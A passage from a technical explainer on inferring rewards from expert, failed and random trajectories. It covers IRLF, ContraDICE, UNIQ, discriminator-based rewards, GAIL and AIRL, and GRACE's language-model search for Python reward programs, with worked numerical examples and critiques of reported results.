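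The same schedule protects the good parts of a failed attempt. Suppose the failures pass through the hazard but reach the goal 90% of the time, while the expert always reaches it. A learner that reaches the goal 40% of the time would get a failure weight of −0.5 for the goal at λ = 1, which is the harm Lee and colleagues warned of. As the expert part raises the learner's success rate towards 90%, this penalty shrinks to zero, and at 100% it becomes a small bonus of 0.1. Meanwhile, the hazard's failure weight approaches −3.0 as contacts become rare. IRLF can therefore separate the good and bad parts of a failure without anyone marking the mistake, provided that the features distinguish them. If a single feature for "being in the bottom row" covered both the hazard and the goal, IRLF could not penalise one without penalising the other.

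The failures determine the direction of the penalty, but its size depends largely on the user's choice of λ. For a learner that never touches the hazard, the same failures give a failure weight of −3.0 at λ = 1 and −0.6 at λ = 5.

### Navigation, a factory and a robot

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a simulated robot reaching a target while an obstacle moves through the same grid. They wrote one reward function for the expert and another for the failures, then computed a policy for each to produce the trajectories. They trained IRLF and expert-only IRL from five starting states and tested the resulting policies from starting states sampled across the whole task. A good policy scores high under the expert's reward and low under the failures' reward. They ran each scenario 20 times, with 60 iterations per run.

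| Scenario | The expert's reward favours | The failures' reward favours | IRLF compared with expert-only IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle | Better under the expert's reward, similar under the failures' |
| Overlapping | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the target, hitting the obstacle | Better under the expert's reward, but also earned more under the failures' |
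| Complementary | Reaching the target only | Hitting the obstacle only | Better under both |

In the overlapping scenario, IRLF went quickly to the target even though the failures did too, as the goal example above would predict. The failures can add the most in the complementary scenario, because the expert ignores the obstacle. In that scenario, IRLF earned less under the failures' reward than the expert trajectories did. Gradually lowering λ made learning steadier in all three scenarios, but slower in the contrasting and complementary ones.

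Shiarlis and colleagues also plotted the inferred rewards for the contrasting scenario. Expert-only IRL gave a flat reward around the obstacle, while IRLF gave the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward. This is direct evidence that the failures changed the inferred reward where the expert data had left it undetermined.

The change might not last with longer training. If the failed trajectories start from the same states as the expert's, as they appear to in these runs, every policy that matches the expert exactly is equally far from the failures. The failure term then cannot favour one matching policy over another, and w_E eventually cancels whatever w_F contributed, so a fully converged IRLF learner would have the same policy as expert-only IRL. The gains after 60 iterations therefore probably come from the route the learner takes towards matching the expert. Failures that start from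 other states could also change the final policy.

The second test was a factory task with 512 states, in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. The expert's reward gave the most weight to joining the parts. The failures came from a policy whose reward favored cleaning and painting one part but strongly penalized joining. Over 15 runs, IRLF earned more than expert-only IRL under the expert's reward, coming very close to the value of the optimal policy, and earned less under the failures' reward.

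The third test used 47 trajectories in which an expert drove a telepresence robot towards a person it was meant to interact with, while avoiding someone else who stood or walked nearby. For safety, the 59 failed trajectories came from a simulator, where someone deliberately drove the robot into people, followed them or stopped right next to them. The true reward was unknown, so Shiarlis and colleagues ran expert-only IRL on each set and treated the two inferred rewards as the true ones. They then used policies for these rewards to generate new trajectories for the comparison. Over 6 runs, IRLF did substantially better than expert-only IRL under the expert's reward, but there was little difference under the failures' reward.

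This makes the robot result weaker than a test against human judgement. The "true" reward was defined as a weighted sum of the same 1,401 features that the learners used, so the test could not reveal anything those features miss. No robot drove with the learned policy, either. The test does show that IRLF can handle a task of 837,808 states built from real movements.

In all three tests, the failures came from policies with a purpose, such as hitting the obstacle or breaking social norms, rather than from an agent acting at random. In the nine-cell grid, once the learner matches the expert, subtracting the random agent's feature expectations gives failure weights of about 0.42/λ for the goal and −1.1/λ for the hazard. This suggests that random failures would reinforce the comparison between the expert and a random agent that maximum causal entropy IRL already makes in its first update if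 its weights start at zero.

### The difference of two divergences

IRLF plans over every state in each round and needs a list of features, which makes it hard to use on robots with many joints and continuous movements. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContraDICE, a method for such tasks. ContraDICE learns offline, from recorded data and without acting in the environment. The data are a few good trajectories, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled set.

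Instead of feature expectations, ContraDICE compares visitation distributions. A policy's distribution d gives the share of its discounted time that it spends on each pair of state and action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(d ‖ q) = Σ d log(d/q).

It is zero when the two are equal. With d_G for the good data and d_B for the bad, the learner minimises

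KL(d ‖ d_G) − α KL(d ‖ d_B),

where α now stands for the weight on the bad data.

Subtracting a divergence could make this very hard to minimise. A divergence is convex in d, which guarantees that a search moving steadily downhill cannot get stuck at a minimum worse than the best one. The difference of two convex functions usually has no such guarantee. To see why this one does, expand both logarithms and collect the terms:

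(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_G − α log d_B).

The function d log d is convex. The second sum is linear in d, because the data fix d_G and d_B, and adding a linear term preserves convexity. The objective is therefore convex as long as α is at most 1, meaning that the bad data get no more weight than the good. Hoang and colleagues note that this argument depends on the KL divergence and can fail for related measures of distance.

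The objective also yields a score for individual steps. Let d_U be the distribution of the good and unlabelled data together. The learner's task is then the same as minimising

(1 − α) KL(d ‖ d_U) − E_d[Ψ],

where E_d[Ψ] is the average over d of the score

Ψ(s, a) = log(d_G/d_U) − α log(d_B/d_U).

The learner seeks steps with a high score while staying close to the recorded behaviour. When α = 1, the first term vanishes and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with Ψ as the reward. Both fractions are density ratios, which ContraDICE estimates by training classifiers.

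For example, α might be 0.5 and a step might make up 1% of the combined data. If the step makes up 4% of the good data and 0.5% of the bad, it scores log 4 + 0.5 log 2, or 1.73. If it makes up 1% of the good data and 8% of the bad, it scores −1.04. If it makes up 4% of each, it scores 0.69. Behaviour that good and bad trajectories share keeps a positive score here because the bad data carry less weight. Like IRLF, ContraDICE can use a failure without rejecting everything in it, and it doesn't need hand-picked features.

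ContraDICE turns scores into a policy by learning the long-term value of each recorded action and then copying the recorded actions, giving more weight to the valuable ones. Hoang and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks, with five training runs for each. Each dataset had one good trajectory and either 10 or 25 bad ones. The unlabelled set mixed a large amount of the same inferior data with additional expert trajectories, 30 in the walking tasks. Performance is scaled so that 0 matches a random agent and 100 roughly matches an expert.

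| Method | Labelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | good | 2.9 |
| ReCOIL | good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted | good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | good and bad | 94.1 |

All of these methods except behavioural cloning also used the unlabelled data. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of ContraDICE, where the bad trajectories added 15.3 points. Without any bad data, ContraDICE already led ReCOIL, the best earlier method in the test, by more than that. The adapted version of DWBC, which uses a classifier to decide which recorded actions to copy, had the same three kinds of data as ContraDICE and still failed almost everywhere, so access to negatives is evidently not enough. However, Hoang and colleagues made that adaptation themselves, and a stronger one may exist.

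The walking tasks come in two versions, one with random trajectories as the bad data and one with "medium" trajectories from a partly trained agent. Averaged over the four tasks, random negatives raised the score from 90.5 to 100.1, about half the gain from medium ones, which raised it from 80.4 to 99.2. The comparison is imperfect because the unlabelled data changed along with the negatives and the medium version had more room for improvement. Individual results also varied a lot between runs. The largest single gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, came in a task where a robot hand moves a ball.

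Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraDICE assumes correct labels, which real datasets may not have. *DualCOIL*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same objective and convexity result as ContraDICE.

### What takes the expert's place

A learner that has only failures to avoid can't infer where it should go. In the grid, it could avoid the hazard by going to the goal or by staying in a corner of the top row forever. Methods without labelled expert trajectories therefore need another source of information about what to aim for.

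Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, find that source in unlabelled data. Their method looks for a reward r and a policy π that together minimise

E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r),

where E_bad[r] is the average reward of the undesired behaviour, E_π[r] is that of the learner and ψ keeps the reward from growing without limit. In expert-only IRL the reward and the policy are opponents. Here both work towards the same end, which is to put as much distance as possible between the learner and the undesired behaviour.

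UNIQ then builds its policy by copying recorded actions from the unlabelled set, giving more weight to those that score well. The policy can succeed only if that set contains good trajectories. Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move to goals or press buttons and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. The undesired trajectories came from agents trained to succeed without regard to that cost. The table shows results with 400 safe and 1,600 undesired trajectories in the unlabelled set. Of the other methods, DWBC, again in an adapted form, had the lowest cost.

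| Task | UNIQ: cost | UNIQ: return | DWBC: cost | DWBC: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 27.1 | 23.4 | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Car robot, goal | 31.0 | 27.9 | 47.4 | 32.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 19.1 | 10.3 | 113.2 | 28.3 |
| Car robot, buttons | 65.8 | 5.1 | 178.0 | 18.7 |

UNIQ was the safest method on every task, but in the button tasks it also lost most of the return. Hoang and colleagues explain that unsafe agents got higher returns than safe ones in those tasks, so avoiding their behaviour left few ways to get a high return. They also argue that, in theory, the quality of the unlabelled data should not affect the result, but in the point robot's button task the cost ranged from 12.2 to 55.5 depending on the mix of safe and undesired trajectories. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) also combines undesired and unlabelled data.

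UNIQ treats every part of an undesired trajectory as bad, which Hoang and colleagues list as a limitation. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) addresses this with multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which each label covers a group of items. It uses labels on whole trajectories to learn a cost that predicts which individual actions are risky, and the agent then avoids those actions.

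In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) did collect failures from a random policy, and had people with a basic understanding of each task evaluate them. A discriminator D learns to tell the agent's current behaviour from these failures, with values near 0 for steps that resemble a failure and near 1 for steps that don't. The agent receives a multiple of log D, which is a heavy penalty when D is near 0 and almost nothing when D is near 1. It also gets a small bonus for actions that turn out better than expected.

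This method replaces the expert with the task's own reward, and the agent has to practise in the environment. It is therefore a way to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning when rewards are rare, not a way to infer an unknown reward from behaviour alone.

Wu and Cao compared their method with two methods that learn from expert demonstrations, GAIL and POfD, and with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO, over 10 runs on six simulated control tasks. On a walking humanoid, the better version of their method scored 5,595, against 3,018 for POfD and 559 for PPO. It also scored highest on a two-legged walker. GAIL scored highest on a hopping robot, and PPO or TRPO, trained without failures, scored highest on the other three tasks. Wu and Cao suggest that failures carry little information in simple environments, and warn that people disagree about what counts as a failure.

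In the University of Texas at San Antonio article *Can robots “fail forward”?*, Cao says that combining failures with demonstrations gives "even better outcomes". The six-task comparison doesn't test this, because none of its learners received both.

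## How does telling expert from random trajectories produce a reward?

ContraDICE trains classifiers to estimate its density ratios, and Wu and Cao's method uses one to penalise steps that resemble failures. A classifier can also be used to infer a reward from just two sets of trajectories, an expert's and a random agent's. This classifier, called a discriminator, learns to predict which set a step came from. Its output is the reward, which is high for steps typical of the expert and low for steps typical of the random agent.

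### From a classifier to a reward

Let p_E(x) be the share of the expert's steps that are of kind x, and p_N(x) the share of the negative trajectories' steps. Here x can be a state or a pair of state and action. For each x, the discriminator outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The usual way of training a classifier chooses D to maximise

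Σ [p_E(x) log D(x) + p_N(x) log(1 − D(x))].

Each x has its own term in the sum, so we can find the best D(x) one x at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_E/D = p_N/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_N(x)).

The odds D/(1 − D) are then p_E/p_N, and their logarithm is the log density ratio:

log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p_E(x)/p_N(x)).

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation. It assumes that the discriminator can represent any function of x and that each side supplies the same amount of data, since unequal amounts add the same constant to every score.

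Suppose a task has a corridor, a hazard and a goal that ends the attempt. The table compares an expert first with a random agent and then with an agent that seeks out the hazard.

| | Goal | Corridor | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of steps | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Random agent's share | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| D, expert against random | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Score, expert against random | 2.71 | −0.12 | −3.00 |
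| Hazard-seeking agent's share | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Score, expert against hazard-seeking | 2.71 | 0.36 | −3.91 |

The expert spends most of its time in the corridor, so a learner that rewarded whatever the expert does most would assign the corridor a higher reward than the goal. Comparing the expert with the random agent corrects this, because the random agent is in the corridor just as often. Random trajectories alone are no evidence about the reward, but they provide a baseline, and the learner infers the reward from how the expert's behavior differs from that baseline.

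With the hazard-seeking agent as the baseline, the corridor's score changes from −0.12 to +0.36, although neither the task nor the expert has changed. An agent trained on either set of scores gets 2.71 for entering the goal when it is standing next to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step in the corridor first would return −0.12 + 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.31 under the first set, so the agent goes straight in. Under the second set, waiting one step returns 2.80 and staying in the corridor forever returns 3.63, so the agent never finishes the task.

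The recovered reward measures how the expert differs from the chosen negatives. To maximise this reward, an agent must minimise KL(d ‖ p_E) − KL(d ‖ p_N), where d is the agent's distribution of steps. This is ContraDICE's objective with equal weight on the good and bad data.

### Reweighting a random agent's trajectories

Under one model of the expert, the log density ratio is exactly the return, apart from a constant. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that produces each trajectory τ with probability Q(τ). They look for the distribution P that stays as close as possible to Q in KL divergence while matching the expert's feature expectations to within a small tolerance. The solution is

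P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z,

where φ(τ) is the discounted total of each feature along the trajectory, w is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by Q and taking logarithms gives

log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) = w·φ(τ) − log Z.

The right-hand side is the trajectory's return minus a constant. In the earlier three-trajectory example with a harmful hazard, the returns were 4 for the goal, 0 for wandering and −4 for the hazard. The expert chose these trajectories with probabilities 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the random agent chose each with probability 1/3. The log ratios of expert to random probability are 1.08, −2.92 and −6.92, which are the true returns minus 2.92. Comparing expert with random behaviour therefore shows how bad the hazard is, but only if we know how rarely the expert enters it, and estimating a probability of 0.0003 takes thousands of expert trajectories.

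The formula also removes the need for planning. Maximum causal entropy IRL computes a new policy in every round, but Boularias and colleagues reuse one sample of trajectories. If the sample comes from the baseline policy, they weight each trajectory in proportion to exp(return) under the current reward and use the weighted average of the features to estimate the learner's feature expectations. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of these weights, so the method doesn't require them. One random trajectory of each kind in the example would get weights of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, the same as if the expert had produced them. But if no trajectory in the sample reached the goal, the weighted average would include no visits to it, and the goal's weight in the reward would keep rising.

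Boularias and colleagues prove that, under the inferred reward, the expected returns of the expert and the learned distribution differ by at most the sum over features of tolerance times absolute weight. More demonstrations allow smaller tolerances. The result holds for any baseline policy, even if the expert isn't optimal.

On a 50 × 50 grid, the method inferred a reward similar to the expert's from 10 expert trajectories and only 10 trajectories from a uniformly random policy. Maximum entropy IRL, which first had to learn a model of the environment from the random trajectories, missed the high reward at the goal. In a simulated racing task with 5,100 states, where an accurate model was easy to learn, both methods did nearly as well as the expert.

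The third task was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues gave the method 10 successful human attempts and no model of the toy. They then searched for a movement that earned a high inferred reward, starting from other human movements altered so that the ball missed. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the average success rate over three runs reached 100%. One of the reward's 29 basic features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, so the designers had already built much of the goal into the features.

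### Separating the reward from the value of the next state

A score for whole trajectories leaves open which step deserves the credit. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, derives a formula for single steps. It assumes that the agent can choose the probabilities of the next state directly, but pays a cost for departing from those of a baseline, b. The cost is the KL divergence between the two, divided by a positive number β. If π(s′ | s) is the expert's probability of moving from s to s′, then

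log(π(s′ | s)/b(s′ | s)) = β[q(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where q is the part of the reward that depends only on the state and V is the value of a state. The last two terms are the shaping formula with V as the potential. The log density ratio of a step is therefore a shaped version of the reward.

Uchibe builds the discriminator from separate neural networks for q and V, and trains both at once with logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier. Unless the two datasets contain the same states, a third network estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the baseline does.

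In theory, the baseline can be any policy, even a uniformly random one, as long as it sometimes makes every move the expert makes. The formula gives the expert zero probability of any move that the baseline never makes. Coverage was a problem in Uchibe's first test, on six Atari video games with 1.5 million frames of human play, because a random player lost too early to explore the games. With such data, a classifier could separate the two players by how far into the game a frame came. Uchibe therefore took each state that the humans had reached, chose a random action there and recorded the next state. This guarantees that both sets contain the same starting states, but it requires a simulator that can restart from any point.

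Agents trained on the inferred rewards ended with lower scores than agents trained on the games' own points. Uchibe attributes this to imperfect human play. In two of the games, agents that also started from the inferred values did slightly better than the humans.

For the board game Reversi, Uchibe could use random play as the baseline. The expert data were 100,000 moves by the winners of games between three programs, and the baseline data were 100,000 moves from games between two random players. Fitting the reward to these fixed datasets took about 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for a version of maximum entropy IRL that planned with a model of the game. Agents trained on the two rewards played about equally well.

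Uchibe nevertheless calls it a major limitation that the inferred reward and values "severely depend on the choice of the baseline dataset", as the corridor's change of sign illustrates. The proposed remedy was to let the learner generate the baseline. Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, later combined reward inference and policy training in one method. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification*, kept the logistic-regression approach and its speed, and added a technique for recognising members of a single class.

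### When the learner supplies the comparison

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs no negative data at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from those of the agent being trained. Each round has three parts:

1. The agent acts in the environment, producing new trajectories.
2. The discriminator takes a training step on the expert's data and the new trajectories.
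3. The agent takes a training step towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the first round roughly compares the expert with a random agent. As the agent improves, its trajectories become harder to tell from the expert's, and the discriminator has to find subtler differences. Ho and Ermon show that this process minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the agent's and the expert's distributions of steps, and that it can include a bonus for randomness.

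GAIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with almost every number of demonstrations tried. On the humanoid walking task, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward had.

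GAIL produces a policy but no lasting reward. If the learner in the example visits the goal, corridor and hazard exactly as often as the expert, every density ratio is 1 and every score is 0. The final discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, so Osa and colleagues don't fully class GAIL as an IRL method. With fixed random data, the scores never vanish because the random agent never improves.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by changing the form of the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, uses

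D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is a function to be learned and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of choosing the action. The log-odds of this discriminator are f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The learner's probabilities are known, so the formula can account for them directly and leave f to describe the expert.

In cell A1 of the nine-cell grid, suppose the expert moves up with probability 0.9 and into the hazard with probability 0.02. The learner starts by choosing each of the four moves with probability 0.25. If both visit A1 equally often, the discriminator's log-odds are log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 for moving up and log(0.02/0.25) = −2.53 for the hazard. Adding the learner's log-probability, log 0.25, gives f values of log 0.9 = −0.11 and log 0.02 = −3.91. Once the learner matches the expert, both log-odds are 0, but f keeps the same values, so it is still higher for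 moving up than for entering the hazard.

Including the policy probability also gives the learner the right objective. The learner's reward is the log-odds, f − log π, which sums over a trajectory to the return under f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Fu and colleagues use this to show that their method solves the same problem as maximum causal entropy IRL.

The final f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it rewards copying the expert's choices even where a change in the environment has made them useless. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward and a shaping term:

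f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

This has the same structure as Uchibe's formula, with the learner in place of the fixed baseline. If the true reward depends only on the state, the environment has no randomness and its states are sufficiently connected, then g recovers the true reward up to a constant and h recovers the value function.

To test this, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130, against 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. The robot learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. But on an unchanged running task, the version whose reward depended only on the state did worse, scoring 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

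GAIL and AIRL also convert the density ratio into a reward differently. AIRL uses the log ratio ℓ, whereas GAIL uses log(1 + exp ℓ), which is always positive. If we apply GAIL's conversion to the scores against the random agent, the goal gets 2.77, the corridor 0.63 and the hazard 0.05. Staying in the corridor forever then returns 6.3, so the agent avoids the goal even though the same negatives worked before. Mostly negative rewards create the opposite incentive. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL did poorly on small video games, probably because its agents gained by ending the game early.

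Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose other ways to convert the log ratio into a reward, and kept those that brought trained agents closest to the expert. The best one keeps rewards between 0 and 1. At a log ratio of −2, which they associate with near-random behaviour, it gives a reward of 0.002, compared with 0.13 for GAIL's. On the game used for the search, its returns were 12.5% higher than GAIL's. In tests on three games, it beat GAIL under only three of the five schemes they used to regularise the discriminator.

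### What fixed negatives save and what they lose

With fixed negative trajectories, fitting a reward requires no planning or agent training. One pass over stored data is enough to evaluate a candidate reward, so it is practical to compare many, as GRACE does when it scores reward programs on expert and random trajectories. The discriminator's training data also stays the same, whereas in GAIL and AIRL it changes whenever the learner changes. Chirra and colleagues note that such adversarial training is often considered unstable.

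A method can also avoid the loop without negative trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions and then recovers the reward by regression, with no repeated planning or adversarial training.

The main drawback is that the data don't constrain the reward for behaviour that appears in neither set. Suppose the example task also has a ledge that neither the expert nor the random agent ever visits. Both shares are zero, so the density ratio is undefined and the ledge's score depends on the features it shares with other places. If that score is +3, an agent trained on the reward will go to the ledge and stay there, and the fixed data will never correct the mistake. In GAIL, the discriminator would compare the agent's own visits with the expert's. If the agent spent half its time on the ledge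 and the expert at most one step in a thousand, the best discriminator would score the ledge at log(0.001/0.5) = −6.2 or lower, and the agent would leave.

Guided cost learning combines the two approaches. Osa and colleagues describe it as reweighting sampled trajectories much as relative entropy IRL does, but continually adding new ones from the current policy. Fu and colleagues cite its results as evidence that updating the comparison data is crucial for performance. However, Uchibe's Reversi result shows that a fixed random baseline can sometimes be enough. Random players in Reversi could at least reach many legal positions, whereas those in the Atari games lost before reaching most of the states that mattered.

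With fixed negatives, the reward also doesn't pull the agent towards the expert's exact behaviour. If a learner raises the goal's share of its steps to 0.60, twice the expert's, comparing the expert with the learner gives the goal a score of log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69, which pushes the share back down. Against the random agent, the goal's score stays at 2.71. An agent trained on the fixed reward can therefore reach the goal faster than a slow expert, but it can just as easily overdo an expert habit unrelated to success.

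## How does GRACE infer a reward program from expert and random trajectories?

GRACE, short for Generating Rewards As CodE, compares expert and random trajectories to find a reward function written as a Python program. Unlike a neural network, a program can't be improved by gradient descent, so Sapora and colleagues use evolutionary search. They keep a population of candidate programs, have a language model rewrite some of them, and discard the worst.

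### How the search works

The version in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations has five steps:

1. A language model reads a random sample of expert trajectories and writes the first reward programs.
2. Each program gets a fitness score, which is higher the better the program separates the expert's states from negative ones.
3. The search draws programs to rewrite, called parents, with probability proportional to exp(fitness). The language model sees each parent's code and some of the states it scored badly, then writes a corrected version.
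4. The search keeps the fittest of the old and new programs and returns to step 3.
5. After the last round, the fittest program is the inferred reward. Optionally, an agent trains on it for a limited time, the agent's trajectories join the negatives, and the search resumes.

Sapora and colleagues list GPT-4o as the language model, with a population of 20 programs and 100 generations (rounds of rewriting). At 20 new programs per generation, that is about 2,000 model calls, which matches the average they report for simulated robots.

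The published prompt for step 1 has a slot for expert trajectories but none for random ones. Random trajectories therefore affect the search mainly through the fitness score and the badly scored states in step 3. Expert states show when a program gives too little reward, and states from random trajectories show when it gives too much.

One example comes from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The grid stores colours as numbers, and one early program had the wrong number for yellow. Such a program would give an expert standing at a yellow ball too little reward, so expert data can reveal the error. The program had the right number ten rounds later.

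Another early program gave a reward of 100 whenever the agent was within one cell of its target, so an agent next to the ball but facing away from it would have earned the full reward. The expert ends up facing the ball, so its final states could not expose this mistake, but a random agent that wandered past could. The revised program gives 100 only if the target is directly in front of the agent, and an agent next to the ball but facing away gets 0.5.

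The rewriting prompt shows the reward that the parent program gave each problematic state. Sapora and colleagues explain in their October 2025 preprint that they vary the number of examples and whether these are single states or whole trajectories. If a negative state received too much reward, they add an expert state for comparison. The language model can also write a debugging function that prints intermediate values or computes statistics over the expert and negative data, so it can receive information about the negatives in summarised form too.

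### Two versions of the score

The preprint and the conference version differ in which states count as negative and in how they measure fitness.

| | October 2025 preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive states | Expert states that the language model picks as completing the task | All expert states, unless the model sorts them first |
| Negative states | All random states and the expert's remaining states | All states from negative trajectories, plus any expert states the model sorts out |
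| Fitness | Thresholded difference of means | AIRL loss |
| Trajectories from a trained agent | The model sorts their states into positive and negative | All their states count as negative |

In the preprint, a reward program's fitness is the fraction of positive states whose reward is at or above a threshold, minus the same fraction for negative states. If 90% of the positive states and 20% of the negative ones reach the threshold, the fitness is 0.7. A program that separates the two sets perfectly has a fitness of 1.

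Sorting the expert's states by whether the task is complete provides negatives from expert trajectories as well as random ones. The BabyAI trajectories average about 20 steps, so an expert trajectory with one completed state supplies about 19 negative ones. Many of these are hard negatives, such as a state in which the agent is one move away from opening the right door. A program trained on them has to recognise the completed task, whereas a program trained only on random negatives might need only to recognise competent movement.

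The sorting also brings in information from outside the trajectories, because the language model judges success using its prior knowledge of such tasks. Sapora and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the completed states with 94% accuracy from text descriptions, but only 49% from images. Accuracy from text was still 88% when the steps were shuffled, so the model was not just picking the last step. It also corrected the instructions for phone recordings. For example, when someone told to set a timer had set it without starting it, the model added to the instruction that the timer should not be started.

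The conference version makes this sorting optional and replaces the score with the loss from AIRL:

f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over negative states of log(1 − D(s)),

where D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s)) is AIRL's discriminator with the program r as the reward. Both terms are logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1, so this fitness can never exceed 0. A program that gives every state the same reward can reach 2 log 0.5, or −1.39. Since the search picks parents in proportion to exp(fitness), even a perfect program is at most four times as likely to become a parent as that uninformative one.

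Sapora and colleagues nevertheless report "a fitness of 1.0", meaning that every expert state gets a higher reward than the negative states. This fitness must be an accuracy, and they label it as one in their plots.

A fitness of 1.0 is also the maximum of the preprint's score, and the BabyAI results may well date from the preprint. Both versions contain the program that checks which way the agent is facing and all eleven success rates from the preprint's supplementary BabyAI table. That program gives 100 for success and at most 0.5 for anything else, so it gets a perfect score under the preprint's measure if the threshold lies between those values. It would do badly under the AIRL loss. If a random agent picks each of four actions with probability 0.25, a negative state with a reward of 0 has D = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and contributes log 0.2, or −1.61. The program's fitness would therefore be lower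 than that of a suitable constant reward, even though it ranks every state correctly.

Sapora and colleagues chose the AIRL loss to obtain rewards that transfer to new conditions. But when fixed random trajectories replace AIRL's improving learner and all actions are equally likely, the reward that maximises this loss is the log density ratio plus a constant, so it still depends on the choice of negatives.

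### What counts as negative in each domain

BabyAI is the only one of the three test domains where all the negative trajectories come from random behaviour. For each of 20 levels, Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 expert trajectories from a program that solves the levels optimally and about 500 negative ones from an untrained agent. They used at most 16 of these trajectories to learn the reward and the rest as test data. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, so they treated only the last state of each expert trajectory as positive.

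The phone tasks use AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded human interactions with Android apps. The positives are 28 recordings of people setting a timer or operating a stopwatch in the Clock app. The roughly 800 negatives are recordings from other apps, such as Calculator, Calendar and Settings. The people in the negative recordings were doing other tasks, not acting at random or failing, so their trajectories are negative only in relation to the clock task.

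A program can reject most such negatives just by checking which app is open. In this domain, the language model may also pick out expert states that don't complete the task, and these are harder to reject. For example, a screen with a half-entered time is also in the Clock app, so the program has to read the digits to reject it.

The third domain is MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with four simulated robots called Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues added the learner's own trajectories to the negatives ten times in this domain, revising the reward only if it scored poorly on the new data. They added none in BabyAI or AndroidControl, where they found them unnecessary for recovering the reward. Because the MuJoCo negatives included trajectories from a learner that improved during the process, the MuJoCo results don't show how well random trajectories alone would have worked.

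### A program that states the task

The appendix contains a complete reward program for setting a timer. It extracts the requested duration from the instruction, then reads the timer's digits from a text description of the screen. Having the Timer tab open earns 0.2. Entering the leading digits correctly earns up to 0.7 more, and an exact match earns 100.

If the instruction asks for five minutes, the program checks for the digits 500, which stand for five minutes and no seconds. Typing them on the keypad raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.43 after the first digit and 0.67 after the second, then to 100. These intermediate rewards help an agent learn because it gets credit before finishing the task.

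The code also reveals assumptions that an accuracy score could miss. An exact match counts as success even if nobody starts the timer, as a comment in the program notes. If the instruction contains no digits, the program assumes one minute, so it would give full reward for a one-minute timer when the instruction is "set a timer for half an hour". The program also converts 90 seconds to 1:30 and rejects a timer that shows 90 seconds. A reader can find such errors without running an agent. A negative trajectory showing a one-minute timer for the half-hour instruction would expose the half-hour error to the search.

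Sapora and colleagues emphasise that GRACE needs neither the true reward nor a description of the task. But the timer program receives the user's instruction as input, as do the BabyAI programs they show. The language model has already learned what a timer is and how people write durations, so a few examples are enough for it to suggest a rule that covers durations no expert demonstrated.

### A program that describes a difference

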